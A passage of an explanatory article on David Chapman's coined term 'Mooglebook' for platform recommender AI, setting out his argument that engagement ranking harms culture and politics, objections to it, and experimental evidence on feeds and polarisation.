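# Mooglebook: David Chapman's name for the AI behind the big platforms' recommendations

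## What Mooglebook refers to

"Mooglebook" is David Chapman's mocking collective name for the artificial intelligence that decides what people see on the largest internet platforms, such as the order of posts in a feed, the video that plays next, and the products a shop promotes. Chapman coined the word for *Better without AI* (2023), a book for the general public about overlooked dangers of AI. It is visibly a blend of company names, including Google and Facebook. Chapman uses it to refer to the software, which consists of many separate programs run by rival companies. Each is a recommender system, meaning software that predicts how each user will respond to each item and uses the predictions to choose and order what the user sees. Companies build these systems to increase engagement, which is measurable user activity such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time.

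Chapman says in *about my sites* that he has a PhD in artificial intelligence from MIT and later founded, managed and sold a biotech informatics company. His web book *Meaningness*, which he is writing page by page, is about meaning, self, society and ethics.

*Better without AI* is free to read on the web, and the paperback came out in December 2023. Matt Arnold also reads it aloud, with permission, on a podcast whose episode notes carry short summaries of the sections. Going by Chapman's summaries in *Fluidity*, as the podcast is called, the book has five chapters:

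1. An examination of "Scary AI", Chapman's label for the qualitatively different future AI that most apocalyptic scenarios assume.
2. "Apocalypse now", on the AI that already exists. This is the chapter with the case against recommenders.
3. Practical measures against AI risks, among them ending digital surveillance, requiring computer systems to be secure by design, and giving AI a bad public image.
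4. An argument that science and technology can advance quickly without powerful AI, mostly by clearing away what obstructs scientists now.
5. A discussion of what sort of future people would like, and what part AI might have in it.

A technical companion, *Gradient Dissent*, follows the main text and criticises neural networks, the technology under most current AI. The word "Mooglebook" fits the book's often sardonic tone. In the summary of one section in the last chapter, Chapman writes that people think badly about the future because "unimaginably powerful evil artificial intelligences are controlling our brains". He means AIs that exist today.

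### Between AI ethics and AI safety

Chapman places his subject between two established fields, AI ethics and AI safety, and defines both narrowly. In the introduction to the book, he describes AI ethics as concerned with states and powerful corporations that use current AI to categorise individuals unfairly, particularly where this repeats older patterns of discrimination. A lender's scoring software that marks down applicants from one ethnic group would be a standard case. He defines AI safety as concerned with extreme scenarios in which hypothetical future technology causes human extinction. He thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the worries of AI ethics as insignificant or those of AI safety as improbable, though he remarks that both are easy to dismiss. He wants to add a broad middle ground of dangers that are more consequential than those of AI ethics and more likely than those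 of AI safety.

Chapman calls a disaster in this middle ground a "moderate apocalypse", which is moderate only by comparison with extinction. On the home page of *Better without AI*, he puts the upper end at the scale of history's worst wars and oppressions. In the introduction, he sets the lower end above "run-of-the-mill" disasters that kill a few million people. Recommenders matter so much to him because billions of people already use them. If they could cause a disaster of this size, nobody has to wait for a technical breakthrough to find out whether the danger is real.

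The middle ground overlaps with AI safety more than the definitions suggest. "Apocalypse now" also explores a possible path to human extinction in the near term, a topic that belongs to AI safety by Chapman's own definition. AI safety researchers already knew about recommenders, and there was a body of work on recommenders whose goals serve their users badly. The episode notes for the section "At war with the machines" by Chapman (2023) recommend an interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as an introduction to this literature on "recommender alignment". The phrase is modelled on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people actually want them to pursue. Chapman mainly adds the claims that recommenders are a possible cause of catastrophe and that they deserve attention more than superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental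 task) does.

### How a recommender ranks what people see

Recommenders select the next video on YouTube, the "More Like This" items on Amazon, the films suggested on Netflix and the posts in a Facebook feed. Normcore Tech's *The reign of Big Recsys* (2019) describes all four as machine-learning systems that use each person's history of activity, aggregated across the entire user base. Aggregation makes the method powerful because the software can estimate how a user would react to a post they have never seen from the reactions of people with similar histories.

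The platforms want recommendation systems because they hold far more material than anyone could look through, so some rule has to choose what to show. In IEEE Spectrum's *Spotify, Machine Learning, and the Business of Recommendation Engines*, someone who wrote a book on these systems defends them on this ground, arguing that people have more choices but no more time, and that a good suggestion can help them. The industry usually calls a good suggestion "relevant", which Normcore Tech translates as "what will make you stay on the platform longer".

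In outline, the process goes like this. The platform records what its users do. From those records a machine-learning model learns to predict, for one user and one item, how probable each kind of response is: a like, a reply, a share, a view to the end. The platform then has several probabilities for every item and needs a single number to sort by. A simple way to get one is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

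The sum runs over the kinds of response. The model produces the probabilities, which differ by user and item. People at the company choose the weights, which express how much the company values one response relative to another. Once every candidate has a score, the software puts the highest at the top.

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a hypothetical platform counts only likes and replies, and gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Two posts, one calm and one infuriating, are competing for the top of a user's feed. The model predicts a 0.10 probability that the user will like the calm post and a 0.01 probability that they will reply to it. The user is less likely to like the infuriating post (0.05) but much more likely to reply to it (0.08). The calm post scores (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.20. The infuriating post scores (1 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.08) = 0.85,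 so it goes to the top.

The same two posts, with the same predictions, come out differently under other weights:

| Weight of a like | Weight of a reply | Calm post | Infuriating post | On top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.85 | Infuriating |
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | Infuriating |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.09 | Calm |

With these numbers, the order flips when a reply is worth about 0.71 of a like. A company could also give a negative weight to a response it wants less of, such as hiding a post. Suppose the model predicts a 0.03 probability that the user will hide the infuriating post and a 0.001 probability for the calm one, and the company gives hiding a weight of −30. Under the original weights for likes and replies, the infuriating post's score drops from 0.85 to −0.05 and the calm one's from 0.20 to 0.17, so the calm post now ranks first even though the user and the posts are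 the same.

In this arithmetic, the ranking follows from weights that somebody chose. But a recommender can favour infuriating posts without anyone having asked for them, and without the software having any representation of anger. In the example, the software has only a prediction that the post is likely to get a reply, so a platform trying to encourage conversation could end up with the same feed as one trying to provoke rage.

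The arithmetic puts the infuriating post at the top of the feed, but it can't establish whether reading the feed makes the user angrier by the end of the week, changes their opinions or affects how they vote. Nor does the example show that infuriating posts draw more replies on real platforms, since the probabilities are made up. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), a study of Amazon's book recommendations, distinguishes a recommender that only *learns* what people prefer from one that also *shapes* their preferences by influencing which products they come across and engage with.

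The study explains why companies might want to shape preferences with an idea called the prediction imperative, which holds that big technology companies must keep getting better at predicting what their users will do to secure their revenue. They can do this with better algorithms or with more predictable users, and a reader whose tastes never change is easier to predict. The study therefore tests whether Amazon's system has made it harder over time for readers to change their preferences, using a measure of that difficulty called Barrier-to-Exit. Like most outside research on recommenders, it is limited because researchers see only a biased fraction of the data that goes into the system. Chapman's argument depends on recommenders having a large effect on preferences. If they only learned what people already wanted, it would be hard to hold Mooglebook responsible for damage to culture and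 politics.

### Objections to the name, and to calling it AI

In January 2025, chavenet linked to the book in *Moderate apocalypses*, a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, and some of the people who replied disliked the book's vocabulary. A user called Anonymous Function found it "a very strange read" and complained that Chapman puts scare quotes around things and "makes pejorative names", giving "Mooglebook" as the example. The user objected more to Chapman's use of the word "AI", saying that he describes a search engine or a shop that suggests something relevant as dangerous "recommender AI", and applies the same label to corporate behaviour, web advertising and assorted social ills. Anonymous Function guessed that Chapman's motive was resentment of the success of neural networks after training in an earlier AI boom.

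The name "Mooglebook" is plainly pejorative, and it prejudices readers against the AI before they have seen any evidence. The singular noun also makes it easy to imagine a single agent with one will, when there are many competing products.

Chapman has the stronger case that recommenders count as AI, since they have been machine-learning systems for years. The underlying technology has also moved closer to the chatbots that most people now picture when they hear "AI". *Our culture is AI generated at this point* (jstpst, 2026) says that every major social media feed now uses transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, to decide which post to show. Its list of apps includes X, TikTok, YouTube, Spotify and Pinterest. The post is short and pseudonymous, so it is weak evidence on its own, though it refers to what the companies themselves have published about their systems. Its title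 overstates the case, because a transformer that ranks human arguments in a feed does not write them.

Others also group search, shops and social feeds together. The journalist Kyle Chayka uses "Filterworld" for much the same collection, and Dublin Review of Books' *The Gate Keepers* (2024) lists Google, Amazon, Spotify, Netflix, Airbnb, Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube among Filterworld's members. The grouping makes technical sense because a shop that sorts books by the predicted chance of a sale does the same kind of thing as a feed that sorts posts by the predicted chance of a reply.

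Still, the complaint comes close to a problem with the term's breadth. "Mooglebook" covers both shops and social feeds, which may use the same method but reward very different behaviour. People may reply to a post because it angers them, but few buy a product for that reason. Evidence that a social feed stirs up political hostility would therefore tell us little about the effects of a shop's suggestions. Chapman's case is strongest for the platforms where people argue with each other.

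The charge that Chapman counts corporate behaviour as AI is harder to dismiss. Another MetaFilter user, Molesome, asked whether, if data collected for advertising is the fuel, the root evil isn't simply capitalism. The weighted sum gives this some support. Machine learning produces the predictions, but people running a business choose the weights, and in the invented example changing the weights put the calm post back on top without any change to the model. On the other hand, the weights would be of little use without a model that can predict each user's reactions to each post, at a scale no human editor could approach. "Mooglebook" covers both the prediction software and the commercial purpose that guides it, so the term is a poor one for deciding who is to blame, but it fairly describes what people encounter when they open the app.

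## How Chapman says recommenders damage culture and politics

Chapman's case against Mooglebook is a chain of five causes:

1. Platforms record what their users do, and the recommender uses the records to predict what each user will react to.
2. People react strongly to provocative material, so the feed favours it.
3. People who want an audience learn to produce such material, and so end up working on the recommender's behalf.
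4. Viral ideologies form out of this material without anyone having designed them.
5. Governments, companies, universities and the press lose the ability to make sense of events, and with it the ability to act.

The argument starts with fairly ordinary claims about how websites work and moves on to claims about politics and history, which are much harder to check.

### From personal data to a provocative feed

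In the episode notes of Fluidity's *Practical Actions You Can Take Against AI Risks, and, End Digital Surveillance* (2023), Chapman calls databases of personal information from internet surveillance "a main resource for harmful AI". He expects eliminating them would reduce several major risks at once. Recommenders depend on these records for their predictions.

The notes also link to the US Federal Trade Commission's 2022 announcement that it was suing Kochava for selling data that tracks people at reproductive health clinics and places of worship. That trade is a serious invasion of privacy, but it has little to do with feeds. A platform that never bought location data could still use what people do inside the app to rank posts by predicted reaction. A site could even produce an infuriating front page without personal profiles, by showing everyone the posts with the most replies. Personal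 data would let it infuriate a vegetarian and a deer hunter with different posts. Chapman has to assume that this tailoring does much more damage than showing everyone the same front page would.

The feed favours provocation only if provocative posts get more engagement than calm ones and the company rewards engagement. An article in Scientific American describes both conditions at Facebook. According to its account of a whistleblower's disclosures, the company used AI to keep people on the platform longer so that it could meet its revenue goals. This meant finding the most effective amount of provocative content, and bullying, conspiracy theories and hate speech flourished.

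Even so, recommenders may be getting too much of the blame. The blog post *signal boost autumn 2025* (2025) shares a simulation study under the heading "It's probably not the algorithm's fault, we just suck". The study contradicts the common view that algorithmic feeds breed extremism. Newspapers were also selling fear and anger in the nineteenth century, without machine learning. But Chapman's argument depends only on recommenders adding enough outrage to change what people write, even if they didn't invent it. Experiments on real feeds are the best guide to how much they add.

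### People who work for the feed

Chapman sums up "At war with the machines" in one sentence: "The AI apocalypse is now." He argues that recommenders have co-opted people into acting on the software's behalf. People write the posts that a recommender ranks, and they organise marches and vote, which it can't do.

Suppose someone posts a careful remark about immigration and gets three replies, then posts a sneering one and gets three hundred. They have learned that sneering gets more replies, and next time they may sneer from the start, though nobody told them to. Reporters and campaigners can learn this more deliberately, since their jobs depend on an audience.

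If people copy the posts they see, a platform can quickly become angrier without anyone wanting that or changing the software. Suppose one post in ten is provocative, and the feed gives a provocative post 1.5 times the audience of a calm one. Each week, people model their new posts on what they saw, so the provocative share of new posts equals its share of the previous week's views. The ratio of provocative to calm posts then grows by half every week. Provocative posts make up about 46% of new posts after five weeks and about 86% after ten.

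The example assumes that people copy whatever succeeds and that provocation keeps its advantage however common it becomes. If readers get bored of anger, and the 1.5 falls to 1 by the time half the posts are provocative, the growth stops at half. Chapman's argument makes the same two assumptions, and both are weak points. It also fits some people much better than others. A politician or a heavy poster may well be working for the feed in his sense, but someone who scrolls for ten minutes a day and never writes anything produces very little for it besides data.

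### Ideologies that nobody designed

Chapman calls the result of this process "artificial ideology", a viral ideology that recommender systems create without anyone intending it. In the summary of "Spurn artificial ideology", he counts the corrosive influence of these ideologies as a major AI risk and warns that they may cause social collapse if people don't confront them directly.

In a reply to chavenet's MetaFilter post about the book, a user called klangklangston mentions two ideas that Chapman uses to explain how software that only sorts posts could create an ideology. One is the meme, meaning a piece of culture that spreads as people copy it. The other is "fuzzing", in which programmers look for faults in software by feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it fail.

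A recommender could give a large group of people a shared set of beliefs, enemies and catchphrases that no one person put together. Users post millions of slogans, grievances and accusations. The recommender repeatedly shows these to readers and then shows more of whatever gets a reaction. It also learns which items appeal to the same readers and puts those items in the same feeds.

This mechanism is plausible, but the lack of a designer doesn't set artificial ideologies apart from ordinary ones. Many religious and political movements formed long before feeds existed, as people repeated and altered each other's ideas. A better sign would be beliefs that change when a platform's ranking changes. Chapman would have strong evidence if a platform changed how much a reply counts and an ideology popular there changed its enemies within months, with nothing else in politics to explain it. He also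 has to assume that the feed shapes people's politics more than other influences do, such as family, religion, party loyalty and how they earn a living.

### Harm without a mind

In a summary on Fluidity, Chapman says that agency is a nebulous idea, and that taking "real" agency out of a dangerous scenario doesn't seem to remove the danger. He is replying to the many people who dismiss AI risk because they think machines can't have real goals or intentions. The notes link to a video of white blood cells that look as if they have agency. The cells presumably have no intentions, but they are still dangerous to bacteria.

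Chapman also finds little use in the idea of mind-like AI, meaning AI with human-style mental features such as self-awareness. He thinks nobody has a coherent understanding of what the special mental feature is or what it contributes to intelligent action. He therefore suggests treating mental characteristics as a matter of the observer's interpretation and mostly irrelevant to the risks. "Diverse forms of agency" argues that people who look only for human-like agency will overlook AIs that do agent-like harm in inhuman ways.

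"Agent-like" has to mean something more than "harmful", because a flood also does harm without a mind. Unlike a flood, a recommender adjusts to results. If moderators ban a slogan that was getting a lot of replies, the software will promote whatever gets the most replies next, much as a person whose first plan failed might try another. Stuart Russell also described the algorithms as mindless but influential, in a talk covered by Computing's *Social media*. He called them "not very intelligent" and pointed out that they don't know humans exist. He compared them with the magic brooms in the sorcerer's apprentice story, but said that the algorithms, unlike the brooms, can't protect themselves and have corporations to do it for them.

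A recommender adjusts to results, but "war" is a poor description of what it does. It doesn't plan a campaign or detect that anyone is attacking it. If an engineer changes the weights, it will promote calm posts as readily as it promoted angry ones. "War" may be a fair word for what some users do to each other on these platforms.

### Who is in control

Since engineers can change the weights, a natural objection is that the real agents are the companies, along with the users who choose what to post and share. The Scientific American article takes roughly this view of the companies, describing AI as exploiting people's vulnerabilities so that private interests can guide how they think, act and feel. On this view, Mooglebook is a tool, and anyone who wants to stop the damage should go after the executives who use it.

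In "Who is in control of AI?", Chapman says that AI systems that could destroy civilisation are already running, and that people may have missed their chance to switch them off. This makes more sense as a claim about incentives than about machinery, since a company could switch off its ranking model tomorrow and show posts in chronological order. But a company that did this alone might lose users to its rivals, and advertising income with them. A government could force every company to act at once, but its politicians reach voters through the same feeds. On this reading, many people have some control over a part of Mooglebook, but nobody is in a position to stop all of it.

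Crooked Timber's *"The Algorithm" is the only critique of "The Algorithm" that "The Algorithm" can produce* gives this reading some support. If the algorithms at YouTube and Facebook were the only problem, the post argues, regulators could press Mark Zuckerberg to adjust some code and things would go back to normal. It treats anxiety about "The Algorithm" as a sign that people already live under systems they neither understand nor control. That supports Chapman on control but weakens his case for singling out recommenders, since it makes them only one such system among many.

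His answer is also in tension with his own advice. In a later chapter, Chapman writes of existing and near-future AIs that "We should shut them down". Because of the word "may", the two positions don't contradict each other outright. But the more he insists that nobody is in control, the less point there is in asking readers, companies and governments to act. If they can still act, the objection that people are responsible is fairly strong.

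### The disaster scenarios

The chain of effects ends with institutions. In the book's introduction, Chapman imagines governments taking radical actions that make no sense to their own leaders, and corporations following AI-guided strategies they can't understand. He also imagines university curricula turning bizarre and once-respected sources of information publishing persuasive nonsense. On the book's home page, he says people might sink into helplessness, or they might revolt against the machines and destroy systems they depend on for survival.

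Recommenders alone couldn't do all of this. A feed doesn't set a curriculum or a corporate strategy, so it would have to influence the people who do, or some other kind of AI would have to be involved. It is also hard to say how much would be new, because most people already don't understand many of the decisions that governments and large organisations make. Chapman needs the stronger claim that the decision-makers themselves will stop understanding those decisions.

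One of Chapman's detailed scenarios extends current technology only a little. Generative models produce text or images optimised for engagement, which provoke people into political activism that escalates into a world war. Recommenders would no longer depend on people learning what provokes, because software could make the provocative material directly and in any quantity. The episode notes for "What an AI apocalypse may look like" mention a short story with a related idea, Scott Alexander's "Sort By Controversial", in which software generates statements so divisive that people who discuss them turn on each other.

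Once the posts appear, the scenario still requires online anger to draw large numbers of people into political movements, those movements to push governments towards war, and diplomats and generals to fail to show their usual restraint. Computing calls the spread of misinformation in Myanmar and Ethiopia disastrous, and these are probably the nearest real cases. However, both countries had armed ethnic conflicts of their own, so they are better evidence that feeds can worsen a conflict than that feeds can start one.

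Another scenario, in "What an AI apocalypse may look like", is absurd on purpose, as Chapman explains in the following chapter. This makes some sense, because real events often look absurd beforehand, and a society that had lost control of events would presumably do absurd things. But an absurd story can't be evidence that disaster is likely, and readers have to guess which of its details Chapman would defend.

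He moves quickly between reports about the present and stories about the future, so it helps to separate them:

| Claim | How Chapman presents it |
|---|---|
| Current AI systems do harm | Happening now |
| AI systems that people can't understand make major social and cultural decisions | Happening now |
| Recommenders create viral ideologies | Happening now |
| AI degrades critical institutions to the point of collapse | "Not just likely, but well under way" |
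| People become helpless, or revolt and destroy systems they need | Possible |
| Disasters on the scale of the twentieth century's dictatorships, genocides and world wars | Possible, and more likely than extinction |
| AI causes human extinction in the near term | Possible |

The entry on institutions matters most because it connects the present to the future. In the summary of "Social collapse: apocalyptic incoherence", Chapman also says AI systems have a "proven ability to shatter societies and cultures". "Proven" is too strong. Many societies became angrier and more divided while people were using recommenders, but other upheavals happened in the same years, and timing alone can't show which of these did the damage.

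### Objections to the chain

In the discussion of chavenet's post, klangklangston made the sharpest criticism, though they agreed that there are many reasons to be sceptical of AI and thought Chapman had found some of them. Their objections began with artificial ideology, where Chapman seemed to them to be one more "Computer Guy with a Theory That Solves Everything".

klangklangston's first complaint is that a recommender-driven apocalypse relies on an overly online view of human behaviour. This hits the step from provocative posts to ideologies, which requires that what people pick up from feeds governs what they believe and do elsewhere. Someone can share furious posts all evening and still get on with neighbours who vote the other way. Chapman's best reply is his claim that AI already makes social and cultural decisions for everyone. A person who never opens a feed still lives under politicians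 and reads journalists who do. The reply moves the burden onto a much smaller group of people, and Chapman would then have to show that feeds govern their behaviour in office or at work.

The charge that Chapman treats ideology and political institutions deterministically bears on the last step. klangklangston says that history hasn't supported such a view, and finds it foolish to claim that artificial ideologies have made capitalism irrelevant. An ideology can be popular without capturing a state, because courts, parties, budgets and rival ideologies can each stop it or change it. Chapman isn't a determinist about individuals. He tells readers of "Spurn artificial ideology" that they can resist, which would be pointless advice if a feed determined what they believed. The charge is stronger when applied to institutions, because he claims that their collapse is well under way and so needs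 to explain why the usual obstacles are failing.

According to klangklangston, Chapman also "wildly underestimates" how adaptable humans are. On the invented platform above, the advantage of provocative posts would shrink as readers learned to recognise bait and scroll past it. Institutions can adapt too, for instance by checking a viral claim before responding to it. Chapman does allow for one very large adaptation, the revolt against the machines, but he fears it would do more harm than good. He gives less weight to the small, ordinary adjustments people make to every new medium. It is unclear whether people can make these adjustments as fast as the recommender adjusts to their reactions.

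The last complaint is that Chapman refuses to think through how likely any of this is, and so overhypes some far-fetched risks. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of happening, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance. At 50% each, it would have about a 3% chance. A world war would need several further steps. Chapman's defence is that it is wise to anticipate possible harms in as much detail as possible, and a planner can indeed prepare for a flood without knowing which year it will come. Elsewhere in the book, Chapman calls it futile for the AI safety community to keep asking when "it" will happen, because nobody has a coherent description of what "it" is. That reason doesn't apply to Mooglebook, which exists and which researchers can study. Since Chapman calls his disasters "realistically likely", he should give readers at least a rough idea of how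 likely he thinks they are.

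## What experiments show about feeds, politics and culture

Researchers usually test a recommender by comparing its feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Some use a browser extension to reorder the feed's posts before the user sees them. The political outcome they measure most often is affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Many studies use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

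### The 2020 election experiments

The best-known experiment found that switching people to a chronological feed didn't detectably change their polarization or political attitudes. In autumn 2020, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some consenting users that feed for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the results, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less incivility. According to the summary of *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, the Niskanen Center's interview with Andy Guess, two related changes also didn't affect attitudes: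 one reduced reshared posts, and the other reduced posts from like-minded sources.

However, the ranked feed was unusual that autumn. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues had found that untrustworthy content's share of the ranked feed was 40.9% smaller than its share of the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of the emergency changes. The two measures are only roughly comparable, but if they matched, the share of untrustworthy content in an ordinary month would have been about 22% smaller in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

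The chronological feed may also be a poor alternative to test against. Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies…*, an article on the 2020 experiments, note that Facebook's stock of posts includes those from every group a user belongs to and every comment by a friend. Sorting all that by time rewards whoever posts most. Ravi Iyer worked at Facebook for more than four years, and he and Schroeder say that the leaked internal documents contain no mention of such a feed as a reasonable alternative. So the experiment shows that switching to a chronological feed didn't reduce polarization within three months, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a better ranking would.

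### What engagement ranking puts in the feed

The evidence that recommenders favour provocative posts is much better. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of tweets collected in February 2023 for each of 806 American users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten newest from accounts they followed. The users rated both sets, mixed together in random order. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). If anger scores followed a bell curve, the algorithm's average tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets alone, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations.

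The algorithm also chose tweets that were more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations), and these left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17). The comparison is between two feeds for the same person, so the difference is hard to explain by some people following angrier accounts.

The algorithm also did not clearly give people what they wanted. Users wanted the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations, although they slightly preferred its choices overall. Milli and colleagues then re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. Anger and hostility fell, but mainly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed based on what people say they want could therefore be both calmer and more one-sided.

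Researchers found a similar pattern on Bluesky, a smaller social network. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes how they assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election: one ranked by engagement, one chronological, and one that gave extreme users less weight. Northwestern University (2026), where the lead researcher William Brady works, reports that engagement ranking amplified moral outrage and toxic political content. The third feed reduced this without spoiling people's experience of the platform.

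Not every result fits. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the algorithm on X (formerly Twitter) showed people less news than the chronological feed did, and that the news it showed may have been more moderate. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examines three ranking changes over periods of up to four years, and estimates that their effect on the volume of political posts in people's feeds was below 1%. Political posts aren't always provocative, so this is better evidence about how much politics people see than about how angry it is.

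Other studies found that ranking can favour one side. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 experiments with fake accounts that had watched either Democratic or Republican material. TikTok treated the two kinds of account differently, but because the accounts were fake, the experiments couldn't measure whether the skew persuaded anyone.

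### Whether the feed changes people's politics

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested persuasion on real users without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Their most interesting finding is that switching the algorithm on had an effect, but switching it off didn't.

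People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved to the right on current issues. At the end of the experiment, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The people who switched also became more critical of Volodymyr Zelensky and gave more priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed none of these views or priorities. About three times as many people began on the ranked feed, so a small sample can't explain the lack of change.

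Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. Those accounts then appeared in the chronological feed too, so turning off the algorithm no longer removed its influence. The same thing may have happened on Facebook before 2020. If so, the Meta experiment came too late to detect the ranking's effect, and its null result is much weaker evidence in the platforms' favor than it first appears. Another possible explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which users have to choose deliberately, and they were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for those differences but couldn't adjust for personality.

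Switching in either direction changed neither affective polarization nor party loyalty. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such identities may take far longer than a few weeks to change. This is a mixed result for Chapman. A recommender changed political opinions, but by nudging people towards one existing side, which a biased newspaper can also do.

Researchers have changed affective polarization by rearranging people's feeds. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify hostile political posts on X, such as those expressing contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Their browser extension moved these posts far down the feed for some users and added more of them for others, and 1,256 people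 completed the experiment. After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, while people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

The experiment is good evidence that hostile posts affect readers, but weaker evidence about X's ranking, because some of those posts would also have appeared in a chronological feed. One side result goes against Chapman: people didn't engage more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. This seems to conflict with the Twitter audit, though the two studies sorted posts by different standards. People did engage more with politics than with other subjects, so a recommender could still promote hostile posts by promoting politics. In the first version of the study, feeds with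 fewer hostile posts had no significant effect on how much people used X. The Decoder, covering the study's later results, reports that people spent slightly less time on the platform and liked fewer posts, which would give a company some reason to leave the hostile posts in place.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test that was larger and longer, with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 election. A control group kept their normal feeds, and everyone else got one of five alternatives. Some of these promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues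 found no effect on support for political violence or on knowledge of the news. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 points with the growth of affective polarization in the United States, about 0.6 points a year over four decades. The new feeds reversed the equivalent of two and a half years of that growth, or about 6% of the 24-point total. Polarization also began rising long before anyone had a ranked social feed, so ranking looks like a modest contributor on these numbers. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so changing a whole feed would probably have a larger effect.

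### Polarised patterns among simulated users

If ranking is only a modest contributor, social networks may divide people without much help from it. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) make a similar argument. They built an artificial platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile from an American election survey. The users could post, repost and follow one another. Partisan clusters soon formed, and a few accounts attracted most of the attention.

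The clustering was extreme. Larooij and Törnberg measure it with the E–I index:

E–I index = (ties across party lines − ties within a party) ÷ all ties

An index of −1 means everyone follows only their own side. The simulation averaged −0.84, so about 92% of ties stayed within a party. More partisan users also tended to have more followers, but the correlation was very weak (0.11).

Half of each user's feed consisted of popular posts from accounts they didn't follow. That is a crude form of engagement ranking, so Larooij and Törnberg are not quite right to say that these patterns emerged without recommendation algorithms. The variant that showed those posts in chronological order is a better test. Attention spread much more evenly, but the partisan clusters remained and the link between extremity and influence grew stronger. These results are real evidence against the idea that ranking is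 the main problem.

Larooij and Törnberg's study is limited because its users were language models. A model asked to play a Republican pensioner may play a stereotype who follows only Republicans. Models were also trained on online text, some of which people wrote for ranked feeds. If recommenders made people sneer more, the models may have learned to sneer from that text and done so even on a platform with no recommender. Larooij and Törnberg themselves call their findings a starting point. Simulated users can be useful for some purposes. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulated 13,835 users and found that adding news posts had effects in the same direction as in a comparable experiment on people. But getting people to engage with news is much simpler than the growth of political hostility over years.

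### Myanmar

All these experiments took place in fairly stable conditions, mostly in the United States. The gravest real case is Myanmar, where in August 2017 the army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, killing thousands of people and driving more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. For many people in Myanmar, Facebook was more or less the internet, and hatred of the Rohingya had circulated on it for years. Amnesty International's report *The Social Atrocity* (2022) concluded that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified this hatred, and that Meta had contributed substantially to the abuses and had failed to act on repeated warnings.

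A report like Amnesty's can establish that hateful posts spread widely and that the company had reason to know, but not how many fewer people would have seen the posts or been killed if the feed had been chronological, because nobody can observe Myanmar with the same army and a different feed. The feed's effect is also hard to separate from other factors. The army spread propaganda through its own accounts, Facebook had very few moderators who could read Burmese, and a post that nobody removes can spread by ordinary sharing. Myanmar's governments had also persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived.

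According to Iyer and Schroeder, Facebook's own studies found that weakening some engagement incentives reduced bullying reports and views of misinformation and violent content. The company later stopped optimising political content for comments and reshares. This indirect evidence makes it more plausible that the earlier ranking helped hatred to spread in Myanmar, but a fall in bullying reports is not enough to estimate how many deaths the ranking caused. The death toll in Myanmar, though terrible, was also well below the millions that Chapman means by a "moderate apocalypse".

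### What personalised recommendations do to listening

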